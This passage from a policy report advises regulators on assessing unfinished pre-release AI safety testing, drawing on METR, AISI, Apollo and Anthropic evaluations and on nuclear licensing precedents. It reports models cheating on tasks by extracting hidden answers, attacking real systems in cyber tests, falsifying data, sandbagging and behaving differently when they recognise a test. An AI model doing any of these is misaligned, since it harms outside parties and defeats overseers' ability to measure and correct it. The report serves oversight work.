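A pass mark is of little use unless the developer also decides beforehand how to count awkward runs, such as those in which the model cheats. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had good access, with the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

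When METR counted runs with cheating as failures, its usual rule, the estimate was about 11 hours. When it left those runs out, the estimate was 71 hours, and when it counted them as successes, more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A developer that set a limit of 40 hours but no rule for counting cheating could pass or fail this model on the same runs.

The problem has grown quickly. Seven months earlier, the same choice had moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only about an hour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Every plan should therefore include rules for cheating, refusals and crashes.

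The developer should also decide in advance what it will do if the model fails. The code requires the developer's safety framework to describe the safeguards needed at each level of risk. Before testing, the developer doesn't know which limits the model will exceed, so it has less reason to choose a weak response.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its Astra 6.1 model after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the bar for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done, according to Vanguard. Holding the model back was a sound response, but Jain's statement gave no score or limit, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had applied an existing rule or decided after seeing the results. A regulator needs to see the limit and the consequence in writing, such as "above 20% on the cyber tests,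 no release with network tools".

### Whether the testers are competent and free to report bad news

Appendix 3's examples of suitable qualifications for testers include a doctorate or recognised publications, the design of a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. At Byron, doubts about inspectors' qualifications delayed the licence for a largely built plant. An AI regulator can ask for the testers' qualifications on day 1, when they are still easy to replace.

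Competent testers may still be unable to speak freely. The code defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and that reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. METR meets much of this definition. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access to models and free use of them.

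METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its reports. METR says the staff were checking for confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A regulator should read the testers' contract and insist that the testers be free to send it their full findings without the developer's approval. For in-house testers, it should find out who can overrule them and whether that person is also responsible for the launch date.

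Testers also depend on what the developer tells them. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on OpenAI's assurances, which METR had not verified. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. The European Commission could rely on such assurances more safely, because it can fine a developer for misleading it.

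### Enough time, access and computing power

The code's benchmark of at least 20 business days covers designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. It is an example, not a fixed minimum, and a team with a ready-made test may need less time. A developer that allows much less should still have to explain how the team will do all four jobs in that time.

Outside testers have often had much less time. METR said it tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 in a relatively short time and with simple software around the models, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores (quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

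| Model | Outside tester | Time | Limits on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | "Relatively short" | Higher scores likely with more effort |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Nine weekdays from first access to draft report | Relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | AISI | Six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak | Could not verify the final safeguards |
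| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No dates in the report | No robust measurement, because of cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | Low rates of misbehaviour not substantial evidence either way |

Apollo had three days to test, 15% of the code's benchmark. In one scenario alone, it gave Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, found that the model falsified data in 17 of those runs, and did another 20,000 runs for comparison. It still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour provided little evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing period was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. People need time to work out what results mean and try something else, even when computers can run thousands of tests in an afternoon.

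METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a longer assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March, though it covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. A regulator would want this kind of access when a developer's staff already use an unreleased model.

Appendix 3 lists other things testers may need, such as access to the model's internal calculations, information about its training data, and engineers to find software faults that make the model look weaker than it is. The developer also must not store or analyse outside evaluators' test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. This protects the tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them.

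Testers need enough access and computing power to draw out the model's full abilities. At a minimum, they must be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model in each scenario, and they must give the model the tools it will have in ordinary use. For example, an afternoon of questions in a chat window is weak evidence about what a criminal group with programmers could do with the model in several weeks.

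METR checked whether its test set-up was limiting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance. It let the model process up to 32 million tokens (pieces of text) on each attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the result much. It also tried OpenAI's own Codex software in place of its usual set-up, and the model seemed to do worse. A regulator can ask any testing team for the same two comparisons.

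### Whether the test set-up works

Anthropic discovered its three break-ins in July 2026, when it searched its own cyber tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found the break-ins in six of them.

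In each exercise, the model had to break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the network as a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, its testing partner, knew that the machines were online. In four runs the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company that ran the site and got into a database of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

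Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, it found more tests with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as serious. If a developer says it has checked all the runs, a regulator should therefore ask how the developer chose which runs to check.

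Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, are too few to change an average score much. But a fault like this can distort a score even in a run with no break-in. The score will be too high if the model finds a published solution online, and too low if it spends hours attacking the wrong target. The developer therefore has to check the logs of every run on the faulty machines. If they show that the model never went online, the result can stand. If it did, the testers should discard the result and repeat the run on a sealed machine. If the logs are missing, the regulator should count the run as not done. The developer also cannot use any of these runs as evidence that the model stays inside a closed environment, because the environment was open.

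The same partner had built all four tests. When a regulator learns of such a fault, it should ask the supplier's other customers to check their results too.

Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of the break-ins. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning described the real systems as part of a simulation. Its later assessment found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements. A developer can often confirm within days that a machine was online, but may need months to work out why the model behaved as it did.

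In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, which must have delayed the testing itself, and resumed them under new rules. Testers who use their own set-up for cyber tests with reduced safeguards should now:

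- keep the environment off the internet by default, and confirm that it is sealed before each evaluation
- have the model itself look for ways out first, under close supervision
- confirm that the task has a solution
- give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment
- monitor the runs live, and end any that go outside the permitted scope

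These rules suit any test in which a model uses tools, and some of them also make the results more accurate. METR, for example, found that seven of the tasks it had given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were faulty. When it left them out, its estimate of the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Impossible tasks make a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous than making it look more capable.

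Giving a model clear limits makes a test safer but changes what the test measures. AISI put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cyber exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. A regulator that wants to know how a model handles the vague instructions people often give needs a test with vague instructions, and it is safer to run that test on a simulated internet. AISI had learned this from one of its own cyber tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers from that test. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in the test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

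### Models that recognise a test

Even with a sound set-up, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It may follow the rules more carefully than usual, so testers see too little misbehaviour. It may hold back its abilities, which developers call sandbagging, and look less capable than it is. Or it may do something harmful because it treats the scenario as fake, which could make the test overstate the danger. Testers cannot tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

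Models now often recognize that they are being tested. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. At the setting below, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. These figures leave out any recognition the model did not write down, and OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI suggests treating results from tests the model recognizes much like those from a test whose questions it saw in training.

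Models recognise more realistic tests less often, but they still sometimes do. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the last step of each. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. The monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of 53%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, the drop was about 57%. The tasks in which a model mentioned being tested therefore don't explain the improvement, but Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so.

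A developer may argue that its model misbehaved only because it knew the situation was fake. The attacks by Anthropic's Mythos 5 on real systems are a strong reason not to accept this without further evidence, because the model repeatedly wrote during them that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later recreated the scenario in a real simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would act on the real internet.

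The regulator should ask how often the model recognised that it was being tested, reported next to each result, and for the result with and without the affected runs. It should also ask whether the developer has trained the model on its written reasoning, because that can teach a model to stop mentioning tests without making it any less likely to notice them. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

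### What a regulator could sign about Model M

Suppose the regulator spends day 12 checking Model M's files. The developer has planned tests for all four risks and fixed its limits on day 1. The biological and cyber teams tested the version the developer wants to release. The biological testers are well qualified and free to write to the regulator directly. The manipulation team has eight days left to run and analyse all its tests. Nobody has checked whether the cyber tests used the network with the disconnected off switch.

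Government testers have already used suitably cautious wording. In their report on OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British institutes, called their results a partial assessment at a particular point in time. They warned that an updated version might produce different findings, and that nobody should take the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. A regulator can add what it has checked:

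| Could sign on day 12 | Could not sign on day 12 |
|---|---|
| "The plan has tests for each of the four risks the developer identified." | "The plan covers every serious risk from Model M." |
| "The developer set its cyber limit at 20% on day 1. We have not accepted that this limit is low enough." | "Model M is within safe limits for cyber offence." |
| "The biological team tested the version proposed for release, and we found no fault in its methods." | "Independent experts have confirmed that Model M is safe." |
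| "All 250 loss-of-control results are invalid. The 300 cyber results are provisional until the developer rules out the same fault." | "Model M has shown no sign of interfering with its off switch." |
| "The developer has not shown that eight days is enough for the manipulation tests." | "Testing is on course to finish on day 20." |

The regulator should date the statement and include the model's digital fingerprint, so that the developer cannot reuse the statement for a later version.

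The regulator could also reject a bad plan on day 12. If the developer had planned no manipulation tests, the regulator could write that the programme would not support a claim of safety on that risk, whatever the other results were. The developer would then have eight days before its planned finish to start adding them.

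## Work out what partial results show

By day 12, Model M's developer has 300 valid cyber results out of 600 and may ask the regulator to take some assurance from them. The regulator can calculate how much assurance they provide. Suppose the results pass the check for the disconnected off switch, and Model M didn't complete any of the 300 attacks the testers set it. If a completed attack counts as a failure, the record so far is 300 tests and no failures.

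### No failures in 300 tests

If a model's true failure rate is p, it has a 1 − p chance of passing each test and a (1 − p)^n chance of passing all of n independent tests. A model that fails 2% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row about once in 430 attempts, so the regulator can more or less rule that rate out after 300 tests without a failure. A model that fails 0.5% of the time would pass them all in 22% of attempts, so that rate remains quite possible.

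The conventional dividing line, the 95% upper limit, is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n unless n is small. For Model M's 300 tests, the exact limit is 0.99%, and 3/n gives 1%.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit | Failures in ten million comparable requests, at the limit | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
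|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99,000 | 74% |
| 600 | 0.50% | 50,000 | 55% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | Practically none |

The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of Model M's true failure rate, which may be zero. But 300 tests without a failure cannot rule out about 100,000 failures in ten million requests. Completing the other 300, also without a failure, would only halve that number.

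Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to public safety tests. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.57%, or one in 174, which is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%. But a model that fails once in a thousand requests would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

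Developers often report a score with an error bar instead. The standard formula for the bar assumes a large sample, and it gives a margin of error of zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such bars are usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A regulator should ask for the number of tests and failures and calculate the limit from them.

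### Why half the tests are not half the assurance

The first 300 cyber tests lowered the limit from 100% to 1%, and the second 300 can lower it only to 0.5%. A half-finished programme for a single risk may therefore have already achieved most of the reduction it can. A programme that has finished testing two risks out of four is in a much worse position, because the limit for each untested risk is still 100%. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result puts no limit on failures among inputs unlike the ones tested, unless someone can show how the two are related.

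Suppose the biological tests were clean too, and the developer expects 90% of the risky requests to Model M to concern biology or hacking:

| Risk | Share of risky requests | Clean tests | Limit for this risk | Contribution to the overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 30% | 600 | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Cyber offence | 60% | 300 | 1% | 0.60% |
| Loss of control | 5% | 0 | 100% | 5% |
| Manipulation | 5% | 0 | 100% | 5% |
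| All | 100% | 900 | | 10.75% |

The two untested risks account for a tenth of the requests and 93% of the overall limit. Another 300 clean cyber tests would lower the total only to 10.45%, whereas 200 clean manipulation tests would lower it to 5.8%. A developer short of time should therefore start on an empty row before it completes a half-full one. (Adding limits together weakens the guarantee. With two tested risks at 95% each, the regulator can be only 90% sure that both limits hold.)

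Nobody expects Model M to fail every manipulation test, and the developer may have good reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as results from a similar model. Those reasons are separate evidence that the regulator has to examine on its merits, and the 900 clean tests don't strengthen them.

The table also counts every failure equally, although helping with a nerve agent is worse than writing a misleading advertisement. In testimony in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files, Ericksen, the intervenors' statistician at Byron, similarly faulted the utility for setting its statistical criteria without separating items by how much they mattered to safety. For AI, the simplest answer is to set a limit for each risk and not let a good average make up for exceeding any of them.

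### Easy tests often come first

A computer can run hundreds of single-question tests overnight, while expert red-teamers may need weeks of notice. Early results therefore tend to come from the tests that are easier to run.

Suppose a programme has 400 automated tests, which the model would fail 0.1% of the time, and 200 expert tests, which it would fail 3% of the time. If the developer runs the automated tests first, it has a 67% chance of seeing no failures, in which case it would calculate an upper limit of 0.75% on the failure rate. The model would then fail about six of the expert tests. If the developer instead started with 200 automated and 100 expert tests, the same proportions as in the full programme, it would have only a 4% chance of seeing no failures in those 300 tests.

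Shuffling the tests solves this where practical, because any part of a shuffled list is a fair sample of the whole. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which presents software for ending evaluations early, notes that Inspect, a common framework for running tests, shuffles them only if the user asks. It also warns that choosing the next test based on earlier results can make the decision to stop unreliable. Where shuffling is impractical, as with expert sessions, the developer should report the easy and hard tests on separate lines, and the regulator should apply the limit from the easy tests only to easy requests.

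### Stopping at the first good result

A developer that watches its results come in can stop testing when they look good. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests in a set. If the developer runs ten such sets and reports the best one, the chance that it can report a set with no failures is about 40%.

The same thing happens more innocently when researchers check a comparison several times. A conventional significance test has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good treatments. If researchers repeat the test as data accumulate, the chance of at least one such false alarm rises to 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred, according to Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. In a survey that Pocock describes, researchers had looked at the results early in 33 of 40 cancer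 trials. Of the 38 trials for which they answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, warn that this "peeking" also invalidates the usual statistics in AI evaluation. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measures the effect in a simulation with six equally good models and 200 looks at the results. Ordinary methods ranked the models wrongly in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for a method designed for constant monitoring. With one planned look, the ordinary methods erred less than 4% of the time, so the repeated looks caused most of the errors.

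Clinical researchers deal with this by fixing in advance how many times they will look at the data and requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single analysis would need. Under Pocock's rule, a trial with five looks needs a result at the 1.58% level each time. Pocock applied it to a lymphoma trial in which tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on another. Although the second combination would have counted as better in an ordinary test at the 5% level, the result was interesting but inconclusive under the stricter rule.

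Another common rule, O'Brien–Fleming, makes it very hard to stop early and leaves the final test almost unchanged. It sets thresholds for the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. In an ordinary test, this ratio has to exceed 1.96. With four looks at the data, it has to exceed 4.048 at the first, 2.862 at the second, 2.337 at the third and 2.024 at the last, according to *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* (Lew, Liang and Doros, 2015).

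Suppose Model M's developer wants to show that it refuses dangerous requests more reliably than its predecessor, which fails 10% of the time. Each model gets its own 600 requests, and the developer looks at the results four times:

| Requests per model | Failures by the old model | Most failures allowed for Model M, ordinary test | Most failures allowed, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 6 | None would be few enough |
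| 300 | 30 | 17 | 12 |
| 450 | 45 | 28 | 26 |
| 600 | 60 | 41 | 40 |

After 150 requests, even a perfect score would not let the developer stop and claim success. To claim success at the end, it needs only one failure fewer than in an ordinary test. This protection adds little to the size of a test. Lew and colleagues put the requirement at 1,024 subjects, compared with 1,000 for a trial that analyzes its results only once.

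Some statisticians would say that the problem is exaggerated, because a conclusion in Bayesian statistics depends on the data and the analyst's prior beliefs, not on why testing stopped. *Knowing When to Stop* relies on this principle, but it also requires the tests to be a fair sample and the model to behave consistently throughout. A regulator would also have to agree with the developer's prior beliefs. A written stopping rule is easier to check.

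The rule should restrict only claims of success. If a serious failure appears at test 40, the developer should act on it at once. Pocock also advised some secrecy about interim results, because investigators who see a promising trend may behave differently. AI developers have the same reason to keep running totals from the people planning the launch.

### How often a weak inspector would pass at Byron

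Chance also affects who passes when the pass mark is agreed beforehand. The pass mark at Byron was 95% agreement with the reinspectors on objective items, so an inspector with 200 items rechecked could have at most ten disagreements. An inspector whose true agreement rate was 93% would have 14 on average. By the binomial formula, the chance of ten or fewer would be 16.6%, so about one in six such inspectors would pass.

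An inspector who failed could still pass on the next 90 days of work. If that work again covered 200 items, the weak inspector's overall chance of passing would rise to 30%. The follow-up stage mainly protected good inspectors. One with a true rate of 97% would fail the first stage 4% of the time, but both stages only about once in 600 times.

A small change to the rule would have kept out most of the extra weak inspectors. If the utility had required 95% agreement over both periods combined after a first failure, the 93% inspector's chance of passing would have been about 19%. An AI developer that reruns a failed set of tests should likewise combine the results of both runs instead of counting only the second.

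The number of items matters more than the second stage. Byron's programme accepted most inspectors with as few as 50 recheckable items. The 93% inspector would pass the first stage 31% of the time on 50 items, but less than 1% of the time on 1,000.

But at Byron every sampled inspector from the three main contractors passed the objective test at the first stage. If five inspectors all had a true rate of 93% and 200 items each, the chance of all five passing would be about one in 8,000. So the programme was very unlikely to miss a weak workforce, though it could easily have missed one weak inspector. The rule also required a recheck of all remaining accessible work by any inspector who failed twice, as 70% of weak inspectors would. Similarly, an AI test plan should require the developer to test a whole area more widely if the model fails a second set of tests there, whatever its average score.

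### Tests that resemble one another

These calculations all assume that the tests are independent, but testers often write one scenario and vary the names, places or software. Suppose Model M's 300 cyber tests are 30 scenarios with ten versions each. The limit is then somewhere between 1% and 9.5%. It is 1% if the versions behave like separate tests, and 9.5% if a model that passes one version always passes the other nine, because the developer has in effect run only 30 tests.

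*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on school mathematics questions. When 100 questions came from 100 templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one selection to another. With ten questions from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time.

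The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ measures how alike their results are. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74 for the mathematics questions but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. With Model M's ten versions per scenario, a ρ of 0.74 would reduce 300 tests to about 39, and a ρ of 0.04 would reduce them to about 220. Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number into the formula for the limit gives only an approximation, but this is still much better than making no correction.

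A clean record cannot show how alike the tests are, as happened at Byron. Anand Singh, an engineer at the firm that designed the plant, used the rule of three, 1 − 2.9955/n, to calculate the reliability of the contractors' work, and got more than 99% for nearly every type of inspection. Ericksen objected that the formula worked only if the inspectors were all alike, and calculated from the recorded discrepancies that they were not. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff's proposed decision, Ericksen agreed that the correlation would have been zero if he had counted only faults that mattered to the design. The staff thought this answered his objection, but there were no such faults, and data without failures would give zero however the failures might have clustered. An AI developer should therefore estimate the correlation ρ from earlier models that did fail, as Qiu did with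 results from other systems.

Developers also have to say what they are counting. Kaur cites the safety document for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers collected five answers to each prompt, but the document does not say how many of those 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot work out how often a user would get a harmful answer.

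### Attackers keep trying

If a model's failure rate is 1%, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from each refusal. A universal jailbreak like the one AISI found in GPT-5.5 could raise the failure rate to nearly 100% for everyone who hears about it, even if ordinary prompts had never produced a failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from small tests. For each prompt, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, which may be above zero even if the model refuses the first time. They then used the ten highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the actual value for 86% of the misuse cases. Across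 their misuse experiments, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

A developer can learn more from unfinished testing this way than by counting passes. Model M's developer could collect more answers to the prompts it has already used and see whether any are close to failing. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates for a prompt settle after roughly 20 to 50 answers. However, Jones and colleagues assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts and that attackers would not adapt. The method can't predict what a determined expert will find, or anything about a risk that hasn't been tested.

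Kaur argues that an expert red-teamer who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. One trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. If it fails to break Model M, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 requests rather than once in 1,000. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, failing to break Model M lowers the odds only by a factor of 1.5. The regulator should therefore ask how often the team breaks models known to be unsafe and how often it breaks acceptable ones.

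### Results from an earlier version

If the developer ran 200 of the 300 cyber tests before a round of further training, only the other 100 apply directly to the current model, and the limit goes back up to 3%. Repeating a sample of 50 tests would detect a large deterioration, but even 50 clean results would leave a limit of 5.8%, so they cannot confirm a rate of 1% by themselves. The regulator needs another reason to think the training did not change how the model behaves in cyber tests.

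### When a partial result is enough

One serious failure can be enough to block a release. If Model M gives working instructions for a biological weapon and testers can reproduce the result, they have shown that it can do this, however many other tests it passes. The regulator can then refuse to allow the release of that version with those safeguards.

A single failure matters because of its severity. Finding one failure in 300 tests rather than none raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from 1% to 1.6%. When failures are frequent and minor, finding just one may even be reassuring. Kaur considers whether the true failure rate on a set of 520 prompts is 1% or 0.5%. One failure favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would normally produce about five, and no failures would favour it more strongly. But if the possible rates are one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, finding no failures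 provides almost no evidence, and a single failure provides about 26 times as much.

With a fixed pass mark, the result can also become certain before testing ends, though a failure can be certain much sooner than a pass. On the 600 cyber tests, Model M fails once it reaches its developer's limit of 20%, or 120 successful attacks, which could happen as early as test 120. A pass becomes certain only when too few tests are left for the model to reach 120 successes, which is after test 481 at the earliest.

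With shuffled tests, the developer doesn't need that certainty. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of even 14 clean tests in a row would be less than 5%. Model M's 300 clean results would be convincing evidence that its rate is below the developer's own 20% mark, provided the tests were run in random order and differed enough from one another. The regulator would still have to decide whether 20% was a sensible mark for this type of harm.

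For severe harm, a regulator would want a far lower failure rate, and passed tests accumulate too slowly to establish one. Kaur considers a regulator that initially thinks two failure rates are equally likely and judges an unsafe release to be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs 915 tests without a failure to accept that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. It needs 9,204 to accept one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000, and 92,097 to accept one in 20,000 rather than one in 10,000.

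## Choose restrictions that can stand in for missing results

Model M's developer cannot finish its 1,800 tests by the planned date, let alone the tens of thousands that might establish a very low failure rate. If the regulator allows any use of the model in the meantime, something other than test results has to protect people, which in practice means restricting who can use the model, what it can do, or where it runs.

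A restriction can temporarily stand in for a missing result if it meets three conditions. First, it must limit the harm that the missing test was meant to rule out. A short customer list, for example, does a lot to contain a model that might spread propaganda on a large scale, but much less to contain one that could help a single customer make a nerve agent. Second, someone must have tested the restriction itself. Third, if the late result is bad, the developer must be able to withdraw access and undo most of the effects of that access.

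### Permission in steps at Diablo Canyon

Nuclear regulators restrict a new plant by letting it start up in steps. The best-documented case with safety work unfinished is Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the Californian coast about three miles from an undersea fault. On 22 September 1981 the NRC licensed the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), to load fuel into the first reactor and test it at up to 5% of full power. Within days PG&E found an error in the earthquake design of pipes and equipment inside the reactor building. It reported the error, put off loading the fuel, and found more errors when it rechecked other parts of the design. NRC staff then found that PG&E had not properly controlled the design information it exchanged with its earthquake consultants.

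The commissioners suspended the licence on 19 November. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Suspending License* (1981) states that the NRC would not have issued the licence if it had known of these problems. To get the licence back, PG&E had to have independent companies verify the design. The NRC had to approve the companies and their plan, after giving the governor of California and the plant's opponents 15 days to comment on each. The plan had to include a rule for checking more calculations if the first sample turned up problems.

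Commissioner Thomas Roberts supported the verification but dissented from the suspension. The reactor had no fuel in it, two NRC inspectors were on site, and PG&E had promised in writing not to load fuel without the staff's agreement. Roberts thought the NRC could rely on that promise or write a condition into the licence. (Most AI regulators have only the developer's promise.) He was right that the public was in little immediate danger. But the majority did not know which structures, including those needed for fuel loading and low-power tests, would survive an earthquake, and a suspension stopped PG&E from proceeding until it had answered that question.

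A year later PG&E asked to have its permissions back in three steps, arguing that some of the verification had no bearing on loading fuel. In PG&E's *Comments on October 20, 1982 NRC Staff Briefing to the Commissioners* (1982), the company estimated that this could save up to twenty weeks. It still offered status reports on the whole programme before the first step, to give reasonable assurance that no major deficiency remained undetected. The NRC eventually used four steps:

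| Date | New permission | Work still unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1983 | Load fuel and test the reactor cold | Questions the staff wanted settled before low power; PG&E's own design review |
| 25 January 1984 | Test the systems hot, without a nuclear chain reaction | Some of the same questions; PG&E's own review |
| 13 April 1984 | Run at up to 5% of full power | PG&E's own review; doubts about pipe supports; written answers to hundreds of allegations |
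| 10 August 1984 | Run at full power | Formal answers to about 500 allegations; a new earthquake study, due by 1988 |

The independent verification was finished in October 1983, before the first step. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its reasons for allowing low power in an April 1984 order. At 5% power, the reactor would produce between a hundredth and a tenth of the radioactive fission products it would at full power. Its fuel would also give off less heat after a shutdown, so an accident would develop more slowly, and cooling equipment could contain it at a few percent of capacity. Low power was a good substitute for the unfinished work because it limited the damage regardless of which design error the verifiers might have missed.

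It was less clear whether low-power operation was reversible. Isa Yin, an NRC inspector, had found that PG&E was not following its quality assurance programme for the design of pipe supports. He asked the commissioners to wait until PG&E had corrected the supports, because conditions inside the plant would make reinspection harder once the reactor had run. The commissioners postponed their vote and consulted the NRC's statutory committee of outside experts. A panel of NRC specialists visited the plant and concluded that the problem could wait until full power. Yin agreed that testing at 5% posed no apparent risk to the public, and the committee advised that the testing would not compromise later repairs. The NRC then added seven conditions to the low-power licence, most of them about pipes and their supports, that PG&E had to meet before full power.

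By mid-April the NRC had also received about 500 allegations of bad work at the plant. Its staff checked whether each one cast serious doubt on the company's management or on any equipment needed for safe operation at low power. About 300 got only a preliminary review, because the commissioners thought waiting for a written analysis of every allegation would paralyse them. An AI regulator can sort open questions the same way, by asking which ones matter at the stage the developer wants to enter.

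Low-power operation also gave the NRC evidence for deciding whether to allow full power. PG&E's operators had little experience running similar plants, so the company put experienced advisers on every shift. By July, NRC observers had watched the crews during start-up and low-power testing and rated their performance above average. The commissioners relied on that assessment when they allowed full power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1984).

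Opponents feared that each step would make the next harder to refuse. They argued in court that once PG&E had loaded fuel, "bureaucratic momentum" would keep the NRC from considering their objections properly. The court called this fear premature and refused to stop the fuel loading, partly because the NRC and PG&E had both indicated that the loading could be reversed (papers attached to Malsch, 1983, *Diablo Canyon Stay Request*).

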